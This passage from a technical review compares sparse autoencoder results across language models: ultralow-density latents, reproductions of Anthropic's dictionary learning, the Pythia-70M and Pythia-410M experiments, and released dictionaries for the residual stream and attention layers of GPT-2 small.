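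The weights therefore now act as a second negative bias. If there are 200 weakly active neurons, each with a remainder of 0.1, the squares add up to 2, and the weights suppress the latent twice as strongly as the change in its actual bias does. Anthropic trained with the Adam optimiser, which enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients, so the effect in its training may well be stronger than this calculation suggests.

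The remainders $c_i$ depend on the transformer and on $\mathbf{b}_d$, which all latents share, so every dying latent accumulates weights in the same proportions and ends up pointing in the same direction. On this account, Nanda and Bricken's team were each partly right. The direction reflects which of the transformer's neurons are weakly active, but the transformer does not use it to represent anything. The dying latents converge on it because of how the autoencoder trains.

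### How well the explanation fits

Templeton, Batson and Henighan say they confirmed some implications of their account on larger models, but they do not report testing it on Nanda's autoencoders. His observations are a useful check on the account, and most fit it.

This mechanism explains the agreement across seeds, because both of Nanda's autoencoders were trained on activations from the same transformer, with the same weakly active neurons. It acts only on the encoder, so the decoders should differ. A decoder that starts at random and rarely gets an update will stay close to random. The mechanism also fits the missing negative biases, if much of the suppression in Nanda's run had moved into the weights. An unusual text that shifts the normally quiet neurons would switch on most of the cluster at once, which would explain why 95% of it fired together on one example.

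The account also suggests why Nanda could not find a meaning for this direction. Strongly active neurons dominate averages and the main directions of variation, but this direction is made up of neurons that are not strongly active.

Some observations fit less well. Nanda found that the shared direction was not sparse across neurons, while Anthropic's note describes weight on a "small number" of them. The two could be compatible if the small number means a few hundred out of 2,048, but neither source gives a count. The experiment that forced weights away from the shared direction is also only partly explained. Blocking that direction would not make the latents useful, so they should still die. But if the remainders define a single best direction for suppression, it is less clear why the latents should converge on a second one. The commenter's more general argument, that several boundaries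 could exclude nearly all the data, explains this case better.

Neither explanation accounts for what happened late in training. Nanda reset every latent with a density below one in 100,000 every 120 million tokens. After about 1.6 billion tokens, around the thirteenth reset, the latents in the cluster began to fire more often. Their densities rose past his threshold, so the resets no longer affected them, and were still rising when training ended. The commenter had predicted that rare latents left alone would become steadily rarer.

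On the size of the cluster, Templeton, Batson and Henighan conclude that the underlying problem is that the L1 penalty kills latents before they find a useful direction. They add that most latents in Anthropic's own very wide dictionaries also ended up in the cluster. Nanda's choices would have made this more likely, because he had less data per latent and his resets gave each failed latent a new random direction, whereas Anthropic's gave it a specific input to reconstruct. Nanda himself suspected the resets. Arthur Conmy's *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023), based on later experiments with the same language model, ranks resampling as the second most important training choice, after the number of latents.

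Nanda's settings don't always produce the cluster, either. When he applied them to a two-layer model, he got some dead latents but few of ultralow density. He had also switched to the MLP's output, where each coordinate mixes the activity of all the neurons and there may be no weakly active ones to exploit. That would fit Anthropic's explanation, but he changed the model at the same time, so the result can't confirm it.

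### A closer copy of Anthropic's setup

A GitHub user called shehper later followed the original method more closely. Their repository documents a one-layer model with the same dimensions as Anthropic's, trained from scratch on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The autoencoder had as many latents as A/1, trained on 4 billion activation vectors, and used Anthropic's resampling procedure at the same four points in training.

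The results were much closer to A/1's than Nanda's were. Ninety-three percent of the latents were alive, and only 5% of those had ultralow density.

| | A/1 | Nanda | shehper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | 4% | none | 7% |
| Ultralow density | 7% | about 60% | about 5% |
| Remaining latents | 89% | about 40% | about 88% |

The match in the last row is encouraging but should be read as approximate, because the cutoff for ultralow latents depends on the size of the sample. The code that builds the repository's latent browser labels a latent ultralow if it fires fewer than 60 times in the sampled text. Even so, it seems that anyone who follows Anthropic's procedure on a model of the same size can expect a mostly working dictionary. The comparison with Nanda does not isolate the cause, because shehper's run differed from his in resampling, model size, text and amount of data.

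The latents that shehper lists include ones for French, German, Japanese, Hebrew, sports leagues, calendar dates, LaTeX and Donald Trump. Anthropic's latents also included ones for Hebrew and French. The author selected the examples, as Anthropic did for its case studies, and the repository gives no figure for how many latents are interpretable.

The L1 coefficient was also a problem in this reproduction. In an earlier set of notes, headed *reproducing results*, shehper reports that the best value was 0.0000003, thousands of times smaller than Anthropic's, and says the reason is unknown. The later run used 0.001, much closer to the 0.004 in Anthropic's main series of runs. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is a difference in how the code scales the L1 penalty. The later code divides it by the number of vectors in a batch, which is 8,192. If the earlier code left out that division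 but still averaged the squared error, its coefficient would equal about 0.0025 in the later code.

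## Parallel work on the Pythia models

Most of the work on Pythia came before Anthropic's paper, whereas Nanda and shehper repeated an experiment described in it. Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs Smith, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September 2023, nearly three weeks before Anthropic published. The ICLR 2024 version lists Huben first, so the paper is sometimes cited as Huben et al.

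Both teams drew on Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge released in December 2022. In a later exchange beneath that report, Sharkey doubted that anyone could reasonably call the Pythia paper a reproduction of Anthropic's, given what each contains and when it appeared. The two papers are better seen as reaching similar results with different models and training recipes. Such convergence can be stronger evidence than a faithful repeat, because a result that holds across so many changes is unlikely to depend on any one of them. But that is only true if the teams worked separately, and these two had more in common than their papers first suggest.

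### Recovering known directions

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, wanted to know whether a sparse autoencoder finds the directions that generated its data, or just some set of directions that reconstructs the data well. Nobody knows the true directions for a language model, so they made artificial activation vectors by adding together a few directions at a time from a known list, which contained twice as many directions as the vectors had dimensions. Some directions occurred more often than others, and some tended to occur together.

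For each true direction $\mathbf{t}$ in the list $T$, they found the most similar direction in the learned dictionary $D$, and then averaged those similarities:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\mathbf{t}\in T}\ \max_{\mathbf{d}\in D}\ \cos(\mathbf{t},\mathbf{d})$$

They called this the mean max cosine similarity. A value of 1 means every true direction has an exact counterpart. Somewhat to their surprise, a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty scored close to 1. It did so across an almost tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true list.

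The method worked less well on real activations, which the researchers took from the MLPs of a six-layer transformer they had trained on Wikipedia text. They had no list of true features to check against, so they compared dictionaries of different sizes, reasoning that two dictionaries are unlikely to make the same mistakes and so should agree only where they are right. The dictionaries agreed poorly, but even the largest had no dead latents, which Conjecture took as weak evidence that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving that number, since readers made too much of it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. A follow-up in April 2023 used a far smaller transformer, with a 16-dimensional residual stream, and its results looked much more like those from the artificial data.

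### Latents that recur and latents that don't

Conjecture's code was proprietary. In June 2023 Cunningham and Smith wrote and released their own, and reproduced Conjecture's artificial-data experiments, as reported in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Two weeks later they moved to a small transformer with six layers and 128 neurons in each MLP, described in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*.

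Cunningham and Smith also removed a scaling step from the original method. Sharkey's team had divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, so every dictionary size needed a different coefficient. Without the division, a single coefficient worked across a wide range of sizes.

Although the average agreement between dictionaries was low, some latents had a nearly identical counterpart in a larger dictionary, while others had nothing close. Huben examined this split in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (2023), using six dictionaries from the same model, with between 256 and 8,192 latents each. For each latent in a smaller dictionary, Huben recorded the highest cosine similarity with any latent in a larger one. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.3, with few in between.

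Chance alone would produce a score of 0.3, so it isn't evidence of a partial match. In 128 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The largest of 8,192 such values will usually be a little under four standard deviations above zero, or roughly 0.33. Huben generated random dictionaries to check this, and their scores had almost the same distribution as the lower group's.

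Only seven latents in the 256-latent dictionary scored below 0.5. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, less than a quarter of the latents belonged to the upper group. Larger dictionaries therefore found more recurring latents, but the number grew at most about fourfold while the dictionary grew sixteenfold.

Huben left open whether the latents in the lower group were dead, were fitting noise, or represented something real that was missing from the larger dictionary. Cunningham and Smith had already noticed that many of them never fired. Latents that never fire would stay close to their random starting directions, which fits Huben's comparison well. Bricken and colleagues later suggested that the split they found between ordinary and ultralow-density latents might partly explain Huben's result.

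Cunningham and Smith also found that the recurring latents in this model were about as spread out across neurons as random directions. They calculated how many neurons each dictionary direction effectively involves, on a scale from 1 for a direction along a single neuron to 128 for one spread evenly over all of them. The recurring latents averaged about 85, and random directions 82. A similar result surprised Nanda a few months later, although he still found some concentration on individual neurons.

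### First results on Pythia-70M

Smith then applied the method to Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream and 2,048 neurons in each MLP. In one MLP layer, more than 600 latents had a close match in a second, separately trained dictionary. One latent responded to the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX. Putting the word "sold" before the sign, which makes it look like a price, sharply reduced its activation.

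Removing a latent's direction from the MLP did not always change the model's predictions in a way that made sense. The effects were much clearer in the residual stream, where Smith reported more than 3,000 latents in *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* (2023). Most responded to a single word or a few related ones, but others responded to German text, title case, or the question-and-answer format of the website Stack Exchange. Deleting the "Q" that opens a Stack Exchange post greatly reduced the format latent's activation on a later token, so the model must have carried information about the format forward from the start of the text.

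These were quick reports, and Smith said that comparisons with other methods were still to come. Agreement between two dictionaries is also an imperfect way to count interpretable latents, because it can miss meaningful ones that only one dictionary found. Smith later found some of these after training on more data.

### An early test that misled its authors

In July 2023 Cunningham tried to measure interpretability with OpenAI's scoring method, which Anthropic later used too. *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* reports that latents in an MLP layer of Pythia-70M scored higher than the layer's neurons. But in the residual stream, latents scored no higher on average than the stream's individual coordinates, which researchers had not expected to be interpretable.

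The cause was how the scoring combines examples. The score was a single correlation across all the passages, half drawn from those with the highest activations and half drawn at random. Some coordinates of the stream stay high throughout an entire passage, such as one full of numbers. Suppose such a coordinate alternates unpredictably between 6 and 8 in the high passages and between 0 and 2 in the random ones. A language model given only the explanation "numbers" might predict 7 on every token of the high passages and 1 on every token of the random ones. Those predictions correlate with the real values at about 0.95, yet they explain none of the variation between tokens within a passage.

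When Cunningham scored the two kinds of passage separately, the latents beat every alternative on both. This explanation is convincing, but it came after a disappointing result, and changing the measure then carries some risk of picking a favourable one. The September paper returned to the combined score and still found a clear advantage for latents in the early layers. By then the group had trained new dictionaries and also set negative activations on the residual stream's coordinates to zero, and either change could explain the better result.

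### The autoencoders in the Pythia paper

For the full paper, Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional stream. Their autoencoder was simpler than Anthropic's:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^T\mathbf{f}$$

The encoder and decoder weights are tied, the decoder has no bias, and nothing resets dead latents during training. Sharkey's team, whose 2022 work was the common starting point, had used separate encoder and decoder matrices. Cunningham and colleagues tied them because they expected the two directions to be similar, because tying halves the memory needed, and because it makes clear which direction to interpret. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some on MLP activations, where Nanda's results would also be evidence against tying.

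They trained each autoencoder on 5 million to 50 million activation vectors from the Pile, usually for one to three passes. Each run took less than an hour on a single graphics card. For the dictionaries of 1,024 latents in the main comparison, that would be 5,000 to 50,000 distinct vectors per latent, compared with about two million for A/1.

### Latents against PCA and ICA

The researchers scored each latent using 64-token passages from 50,000 web pages. They took the 20 passages with the highest activations and gave five to GPT-4, which wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on every token of five more high-activation passages and five random ones. They used the weaker model for this step because the method requires the model's output probabilities, which OpenAI made available for GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. The score is the correlation between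 the predicted and actual activations over the 640 tokens.

GPT-4 described one of the first five latents in one dictionary as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, and the explanation scored 0.55. The explanation for a latent for parts of names scored 0.33, and the one for legal terms scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than an explanation with no predictive value. The average of the five is about 0.3, so the claim that these latents are "highly interpretable" rests mainly on comparison with other methods.

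The Pythia researchers compared 150 latents per layer with equal numbers of directions from four alternatives:

- the individual coordinates of the stream;
- random directions;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variation as possible;
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are far from a bell curve, a sign that something distinct may be switching on and off.

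PCA and ICA can't find more directions than there are dimensions, so neither could recover a full set of features in superposition.

The latents scored far above all four alternatives in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. At layer 4 (counting from 0), ICA, a much older technique, did about as well as the latents, even though the researchers gave it only about 4 million activation vectors because it converges slowly. In layer 5, the last, the latents were barely better than the alternatives.

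Cunningham and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. Sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or the scoring may fail there because GPT-4 saw only the text that activated each latent, while later latents are often easier to understand from the tokens they make more likely. One of the paper's clearest examples is a latent in layer 5, which gives some support to the second reason.

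The researchers also checked whether latents scored higher because of an unfair advantage. Each latent has a threshold, set by its bias, that filters out weak activations that might only be interference, while PCA directions have no threshold. The researchers therefore tested versions of PCA and ICA in which only the strongest few directions could be active at once, matching the number of active latents. This closed only a small part of the gap. Scoring on random passages alone gave much lower numbers for every method, but latents still scored higher than the others, especially in the early layers.

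Dictionary size made little difference to the scores. Even dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. This is a slight problem for the superposition explanation, because the high scores don't depend on having more directions than dimensions. Requiring sparsity seems to be enough to make latents readable. Larger dictionaries reconstruct more of the activations, with latents of similar quality.

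### Swapping a name with a few latents

High scores can't show that a model uses what its latents represent. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task other researchers had already studied in detail. The model reads that Alice and Bob went to a shop and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and has to predict "Bob" as the next word. In a second version of the text, another name, such as Vanessa, replaces Bob. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to find how few latents they had to change for the model to treat the first text as though it were the second.

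Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the stream's vector at some position in the first text and $\mathbf{y}$ the vector at the same position in the second. The researchers chose a set $F$ of latents and moved each one from its first value to its second:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j\in F}\big(f_j(\mathbf{y}) - f_j(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

They then ran the rest of Pythia-410M's computation and measured how far its predictions were from those for the second text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. An existing search algorithm ranked the latents by how much each one reduced this divergence, averaged over 50 examples.

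At layer 11, changing a few latents brought the predictions closer to the target than changing the same number of PCA directions, and it altered the residual stream less overall. Training a dictionary without the sparsity penalty removed this advantage, so the advantage again depended on sparsity.

Latents did worse than PCA in one respect. If $F$ includes every latent, the formula reduces to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{y}} + (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

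The stream now holds the reconstruction of the second text plus whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct in the first. That remainder can still contain some information about Bob, however many latents the researchers change. PCA leaves no remainder once all its directions are in use. The sparser dictionaries had larger remainders and never got as close to the target. Running Pythia-70M on reconstructions in layer 2 also raised its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, from 25 to 40.

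The patching test is still some of the best evidence in the paper, because it relies on the model's behaviour rather than on written explanations. Its main weakness is that it compared latents only with PCA and with dictionaries trained without sparsity, and left out ICA, which had been the strongest alternative in the scoring. It also covers only one task.

### Apostrophes and closing parentheses

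The paper's closest counterpart to Anthropic's Arabic-script latent is one that responds to apostrophes. Nearly all its strong activations are on apostrophes, though its weaker ones include other punctuation. When the researchers reduced the residual stream along this direction just enough to turn the latent off, the predicted likelihood of the token "s" fell more than that of any other token, as one would expect if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's". The single coordinate of the residual stream that best tracks apostrophes is also active on many unrelated tokens.

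The latent fires on only some apostrophes. One other latent covers "I'll" and similar contractions, and another covers "don't" and "won't". Anthropic's dictionaries also contain many latents that respond to a particular token in a particular context. As with Anthropic's case studies, the researchers went looking for this example. They gave the model a sentence ending in an apostrophe after a name and inspected the latents that fired most strongly on it. The first mostly followed one unusually large coordinate of the residual stream, and the second responded to apostrophes in names like O'Brien, so they chose the third.

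Because Pythia-70M has several layers, Cunningham and colleagues could also trace which latents cause others to fire, which was impossible in Anthropic's one-layer model. They started from a latent in the last layer whose direction maps almost directly onto various forms of closing parenthesis. They collected 20 passages where its activation was at least half its maximum, removed the latents in the previous layer one at a time, and ranked them by how much each removal reduced the target's activation. They then repeated the process on the most important latents, building a tree that runs back through the model. The earlier latents respond to situations in which a parenthesis may need closing, for example after a date or an acronym.

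The tree comes entirely from running the model on text. The researchers also tried to find such connections in the model's weights by passing latents from layer 4 through the next MLP and looking for similar directions among the latents of layer 5, but they found no meaningful matches. They suspected that a single latent's direction is too unlike the vectors the MLP normally receives.

### Dead latents in the MLP layers

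The Pythia group's results were mixed on MLP activations, the site that Anthropic chose. Many latents were still more interpretable than neurons, but a large number never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough for the researchers to score, leaving fewer working latents than the layer had neurons. The early layers were an exception, with a large share of latents active.

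In the residual stream, by contrast, dictionaries with suitable settings could be at least four times as large as the stream before latents began to stop activating.

Cunningham and colleagues attributed the dead latents to the MLP's nonlinear function, which leaves much of the activation space empty, so a latent can easily end up pointing at a region where inputs almost never fall. The L1 penalty cannot be the whole cause, because many latents died even when the researchers set it to zero. This complicates the account in Anthropic's later note on ultralow-density latents, which blamed the penalty for the dead latents, although the two kinds of autoencoder differ in several other ways.

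The Pythia group found that separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more latents alive, and planned to reset dead ones. Anthropic used separate matrices and reset dead latents, but also added a pre-encoder bias and trained on far more data. Any of these choices could explain why only 4% of the latents in A/1 were dead. The Pythia paper therefore gives no independent support to Anthropic's claim that one can build a large, mostly working dictionary for an MLP layer. If anything, it suggests that the claim depends on how the dictionary is trained.

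### What the two projects shared

The table sets the Pythia paper beside Anthropic's main experiments.

| | Pythia paper | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main site | residual stream | MLP activations |
| Layers in the language model | 6 and 24 | 1 |
| Dimensions of the residual stream | 512 and 1,024 | 128 |
| Activation vectors for training | 5–50 million | about 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | tied | separate |
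| Bias in the decoder | no | yes |
| Resampling of dead latents | no | yes |
| Models that explained and simulated latents | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |
| Text behind the language model and the autoencoder | the Pile | the Pile |

Despite these differences, both teams found latents that were easier to interpret than the model's own coordinates and whose removal changed predictions in a sensible way. Bricken and colleagues point out that their dictionaries, like Smith's, contain latents for German and title case and many that respond to a single token. The size of the effect is harder to compare because the two projects chose their test passages differently and used different language models to make the predictions that were scored.

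The two teams did not choose sparse autoencoders independently. Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's paper, had commented on the 2022 report before its release and, according to Cunningham and Smith, had replicated its results on artificial data by June 2023. Anthropic's team had also been trying dictionary learning itself, including on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, according to an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread. But Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still considering them among several options.

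The teams also read each other's drafts. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, who scored Anthropic's latents by hand, and Anthropic's paper thanks four of the five Pythia authors. Sharing drafts is normal in science, and the Pythia results were public before Anthropic's. Still, neither team could have been surprised by the other's results, and any weakness in sparse autoencoders as a method would have affected both.

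The shared text and scoring method are a more serious problem. German, title case and single words are regularities of the Pile, and two autoencoders could agree on them for that reason alone, even if neither model used them. The scoring wouldn't detect this, since *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* found broadly similar quality measures for trained and random models. The high scores and matching latents are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the second team had used different text and a different test.

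The tests of behaviour are closer to independent. Anthropic forced its Arabic-script latent on and the model began to write Arabic, while the Pythia group changed a few latents and shifted the model's prediction towards another name. The experiments used different models and different parts of the network, and neither relied on a language model's explanations of latents. They cover only a handful of latents and one task, but they make it hard to believe that sparse autoencoders were finding only patterns in the Pile.

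## Dictionaries released for GPT-2 small and Pythia

Nanda released his two trained autoencoders in October 2023, and someone he didn't know downloaded the weights and proposed a reason why so many latents were nearly dead. Over the next few months, other researchers released sets of dictionaries covering every layer of Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. Both language models are public, so anyone could run new text through a dictionary, recompute its statistics, or use its latents in their own projects.

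Releasing a dictionary lets many people check the same training run, which makes measurement errors and cherry-picked examples much easier to catch. Inspecting one run can't show that a second would find the same latents.

### Two sets for Pythia-70M

Marks and Mueller (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, released two sets of dictionaries they had trained for their own project. They mostly followed Anthropic's recipe, with Nanda's buffer for shuffling activations and a short learning-rate warm-up. They decomposed the MLP's 512-dimensional output rather than the neurons' activations, as Nanda had suggested. They trained each dictionary on about 800 million tokens of the Pile. The first set has 8,192 latents per layer and an L1 coefficient of 0.001, and the second has 32,768 latents per layer and a coefficient of 0.003.

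| Layer | L0 (8,192 latents) | Alive | Loss recovered | L0 (32,768 latents) | Alive | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.8% | 98% | 3 | 17% | 95% |
| 1 | 45 | 89% | 92% | 11 | 16% | 77% |
| 2 | 62 | 59% | 87% | 16 | 12% | 72% |
| 3 | 175 | 59% | 90% | 40 | 23% | 77% |
| 4 | 174 | 81% | 93% | 29 | 19% | 82% |
| 5 | 235 | 67% | 97% | 44 | 13% | 93% |

In five of the six layers, the dictionary with four times as many latents had fewer live ones, calculated by multiplying the live share by the width. In layer 0, the larger dictionary had about 5,700 live latents, compared with almost 8,200 in the smaller one. Marks and Mueller thought they had set the penalty too high in the larger set, but the two sets differ in both width and penalty, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

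In the later layers of the smaller set, a typical token activated around 200 latents, largely because one group fired very often. Marks and Mueller guessed, with little confidence, that this group came from resetting latents at step 90,000 of 100,000, which left the new ones too little time to train. They suspected that these latents were uninterpretable but helped with reconstruction, making the dictionary look better in the statistics than it was.

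A follow-up beneath the post tested this on layer 3 by deleting all 2,041 latents that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens. L0 fell from 175 to just under 40, while loss recovered fell from 90% to 78%. The deleted latents, a quarter of the dictionary, had therefore accounted for more than three quarters of the activity but a much smaller share of the loss recovered. The remaining latents did about as well as the larger dictionary at the same L0.

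Of four latents picked at random from outside the frequent group, one fires on the line break after the "field of the invention" section of a patent, another on the "is" in "this is", and a third on the last token of words in file and variable names. The fourth fires on parts of LaTeX formulas, pieces of web addresses and other text with no obvious connection.

Marks and Mueller originally greatly overstated the squared errors in their tables. In February 2024 they corrected the figures and pointed readers to better dictionaries.

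### Every layer of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has twelve layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released a dictionary of 24,576 latents for the residual stream at the input to each layer. Bloom trained each dictionary on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText in about three hours. This is roughly 12,000 activation vectors per latent, whereas Nanda used ten times as many per latent and Anthropic used two million.

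Even so, few latents died. Between 14% and 20% were dead in the first four layers, about 2% in the fifth, and almost none after that. L0 rose from 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth, and was 54 and 59 in the last two. (The post's opening summary gives 5 for the first layer, which doesn't match its own table.) Bloom's plots of how often each latent fires showed very few of the overly frequent latents that had troubled Marks and Mueller.

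Bloom first attributed the low number of dead latents to ghost gradients, a technique from Anthropic for pushing latents that have stopped firing towards whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Within a day, a reader found a bug that was visible only in the code. The method gives each dead latent a stand-in activation, the exponential of its input, but Bloom's code applied a ReLU first. A dead latent's input is negative, so the ReLU turned it into zero and the stand-in was always 1. The dictionaries were good despite the bug. After further tests, Bloom concluded that the later layers had few dead latents mainly because their dictionaries were half the width of the earlier ones.

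Bloom gave examples of interpretable latents but no overall rate of interpretability. A latent in layer 2 responds to "President" and promotes presidents' first names, while one in layer 5 fires on short expressions of thanks or apology. A reader soon uploaded more than 3,000 latents from each layer to Neuronpedia, which made it easy to look beyond Bloom's examples. Anyone can use the website to browse a latent's activations, propose an explanation and have a language model score it.

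### An outside check that failed at first

Marks ran his own evaluation code on two of Bloom's dictionaries and posted the results. His L0 figures agreed with Bloom's. He found a slightly lower share of live latents, but he had used only 8,192 tokens, too few to catch many latents that fire less than once in a thousand tokens. He also found slightly less variance explained, because Bloom's code had not subtracted the mean. Their figures for the model's prediction loss differed widely, and Marks thought the bug was equally likely to be in his code or Bloom's.

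Logan Riggs Smith, of the Pythia group, found that Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, whereas Marks had used passages of any length. The dictionaries performed much worse beyond 128 tokens. Marks reproduced Bloom's numbers when he cut his passages to 128 tokens.

Marks's Pythia dictionaries did not degrade in this way, although they were also trained on passages of at most 128 tokens. One likely reason is that GPT-2, unlike Pythia, learns a separate vector for each position in the text and adds it to the residual stream, so a dictionary trained on short passages is not trained on the vectors for later positions.

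The exchange shows how releasing dictionaries can help reproducibility. Bloom's published figures were accurate, but only for short passages, a condition neither researcher had recognised as important. An independent retraining on the same short passages would have reproduced the figures without revealing the problem.

Bloom argued that researchers should train many dictionaries on the same model and check that they agree, just as biologists repeat a DNA sequencing measurement many times before trusting it. A single release contains no such repeats, so the evidence it provides is limited.

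### Attention outputs

Up to this point, researchers had mostly trained dictionaries on MLPs and the residual stream. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. In early 2024 Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda trained a dictionary on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in one layer. They began with a two-week project on the second layer of a two-layer model.

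That dictionary had 16,384 latents. Of the first 50, 24% were dead, and the researchers judged 82% of the rest interpretable. They studied one latent in detail. It fires when a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text appears again, and it predicts that "board" will come next, a behavior called induction. It did not fire when "board" was likely for other reasons, such as after "chalk" in a sentence about a classroom. Deleting the latent raised the model's loss, and 82% of the increase came from cases where "board" was the correct next token.

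One head in the layer was known to perform induction, and 586 latents drew at least 60% of their weight from it. Of these, 450 passed a test for firing on repeats but not on first occurrences, compared with 3 of 500 latents that had little connection to the head.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues then trained dictionaries for all twelve attention layers of GPT-2 small. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024) first described them, and a longer paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), gives the full results. Most of the dictionaries have 24,576 latents, and two have twice that.

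Two of the researchers rated 30 live latents from each layer. To count as interpretable, a latent had to show a clear pattern across its 20 strongest examples and in a sample of weaker ones. They judged 80% of the 360 latents interpretable, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, much smaller than for Nanda's six out of eight. But the raters had trained the dictionaries themselves, knew what they were rating, and rated nothing else for comparison. Like Anthropic, they also left out the rarest latents, in this case those that did not fire in 100,000 inputs.

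Dead latents have remained common in dictionaries trained on attention outputs, and *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2026) proposes a cause. Attention outputs effectively occupy only about 60% of their available dimensions because the heads' outputs overlap. Latents that start in random directions therefore fit the data poorly, and many never become useful.

### What the latents revealed about heads

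Because the dictionaries cover the joined outputs, each latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ splits into one piece per head. The share of latent $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of that head's piece divided by the total length of all the pieces:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Krzyzanowski found the ten dictionary latents most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and read through them all. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, and Kissane and colleagues concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two unrelated jobs. This is a rough estimate, because ten latents are a small sample and a rater can miss a connection between them. Kissane and colleagues also checked one head without using the dictionary. Its latents had suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text and completes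 web addresses. Removing it damaged each task more than removing any other head in its layer.

The dictionaries also helped distinguish two induction heads in layer 5 that appear to do the same thing. The latents for head 5.1 suggested that it responds more strongly to longer matches, where at least two tokens in a row have appeared before. Kissane and colleagues tested this on real text by changing one token so that only a single-token match remained. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

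Their best result concerns indirect object identification, the two-name task that the Pythia group had also used. Earlier research on GPT-2 small had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not worked out what the signal contained. Three latents in layer 5 suggested that it records whether the name came before or after "and" in a phrase like "John and Mary".

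To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of the relevant attention layers with those from other sentences. These sentences had different names and extra text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against removing the layers' outputs altogether. When the only change to the sentence was "alongside" in place of "and", the model retained 43%.

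These findings are stronger evidence for the dictionaries than the 80% rating, because in each case a latent suggested something specific about the model and an experiment that did not use the dictionary supported it. But the findings are selected successes. The researchers acknowledge in *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* that they knew from earlier work which kinds of latent to expect, and probably noticed those more readily. One latent they did not expect predicts "half" after phrases like "two and a".

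### From one layer to twelve

As in Anthropic's one-layer model, most of the live latents that people inspected in the twelve-layer GPT-2 small had a describable meaning, and some had matching effects on the output. Induction latents are new, since induction normally relies on an earlier attention layer to record which token came before each position, and a one-layer model has no earlier layer. Latents that simply fire on one particular token seem to become rarer. Marks and Mueller saw few of them after layer 0 of Pythia-70M, whereas Anthropic's dictionary had many.

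The table puts the two sets of GPT-2 small dictionaries side by side.

| Layer | Residual stream: L0 | Residual stream: alive | Attention: L0 | Attention: judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 80% | 3 | 97% |
| 1 | 15 | 83% | 20 | 87% |
| 2 | 19 | 80% | 16 | 97% |
| 3 | 26 | 86% | 15 | 77% |
| 4 | 33 | 98% | 15 | 97% |
| 5 | 44 | 99.7% | 20 | 80% |
| 6 | 50 | 100% | 19 | 77% |
| 7 | 57 | 100% | 19 | 70% |
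| 8 | 65 | 100% | 20 | 60% |
| 9 | 71 | 100% | 21 | 77% |
| 10 | 54 | 100% | 16 | 80% |
| 11 | 59 | 100% | 8 | 63% |

The interpretable share of latents falls with depth. The raters accepted 160 of 180 latents (89%) in the first six layers and 128 of 180 (71%) in the last six, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. The estimate for any single layer is imprecise because it rests on only 30 latents, and the 95% interval for layer 8 runs from 41% to 77%.

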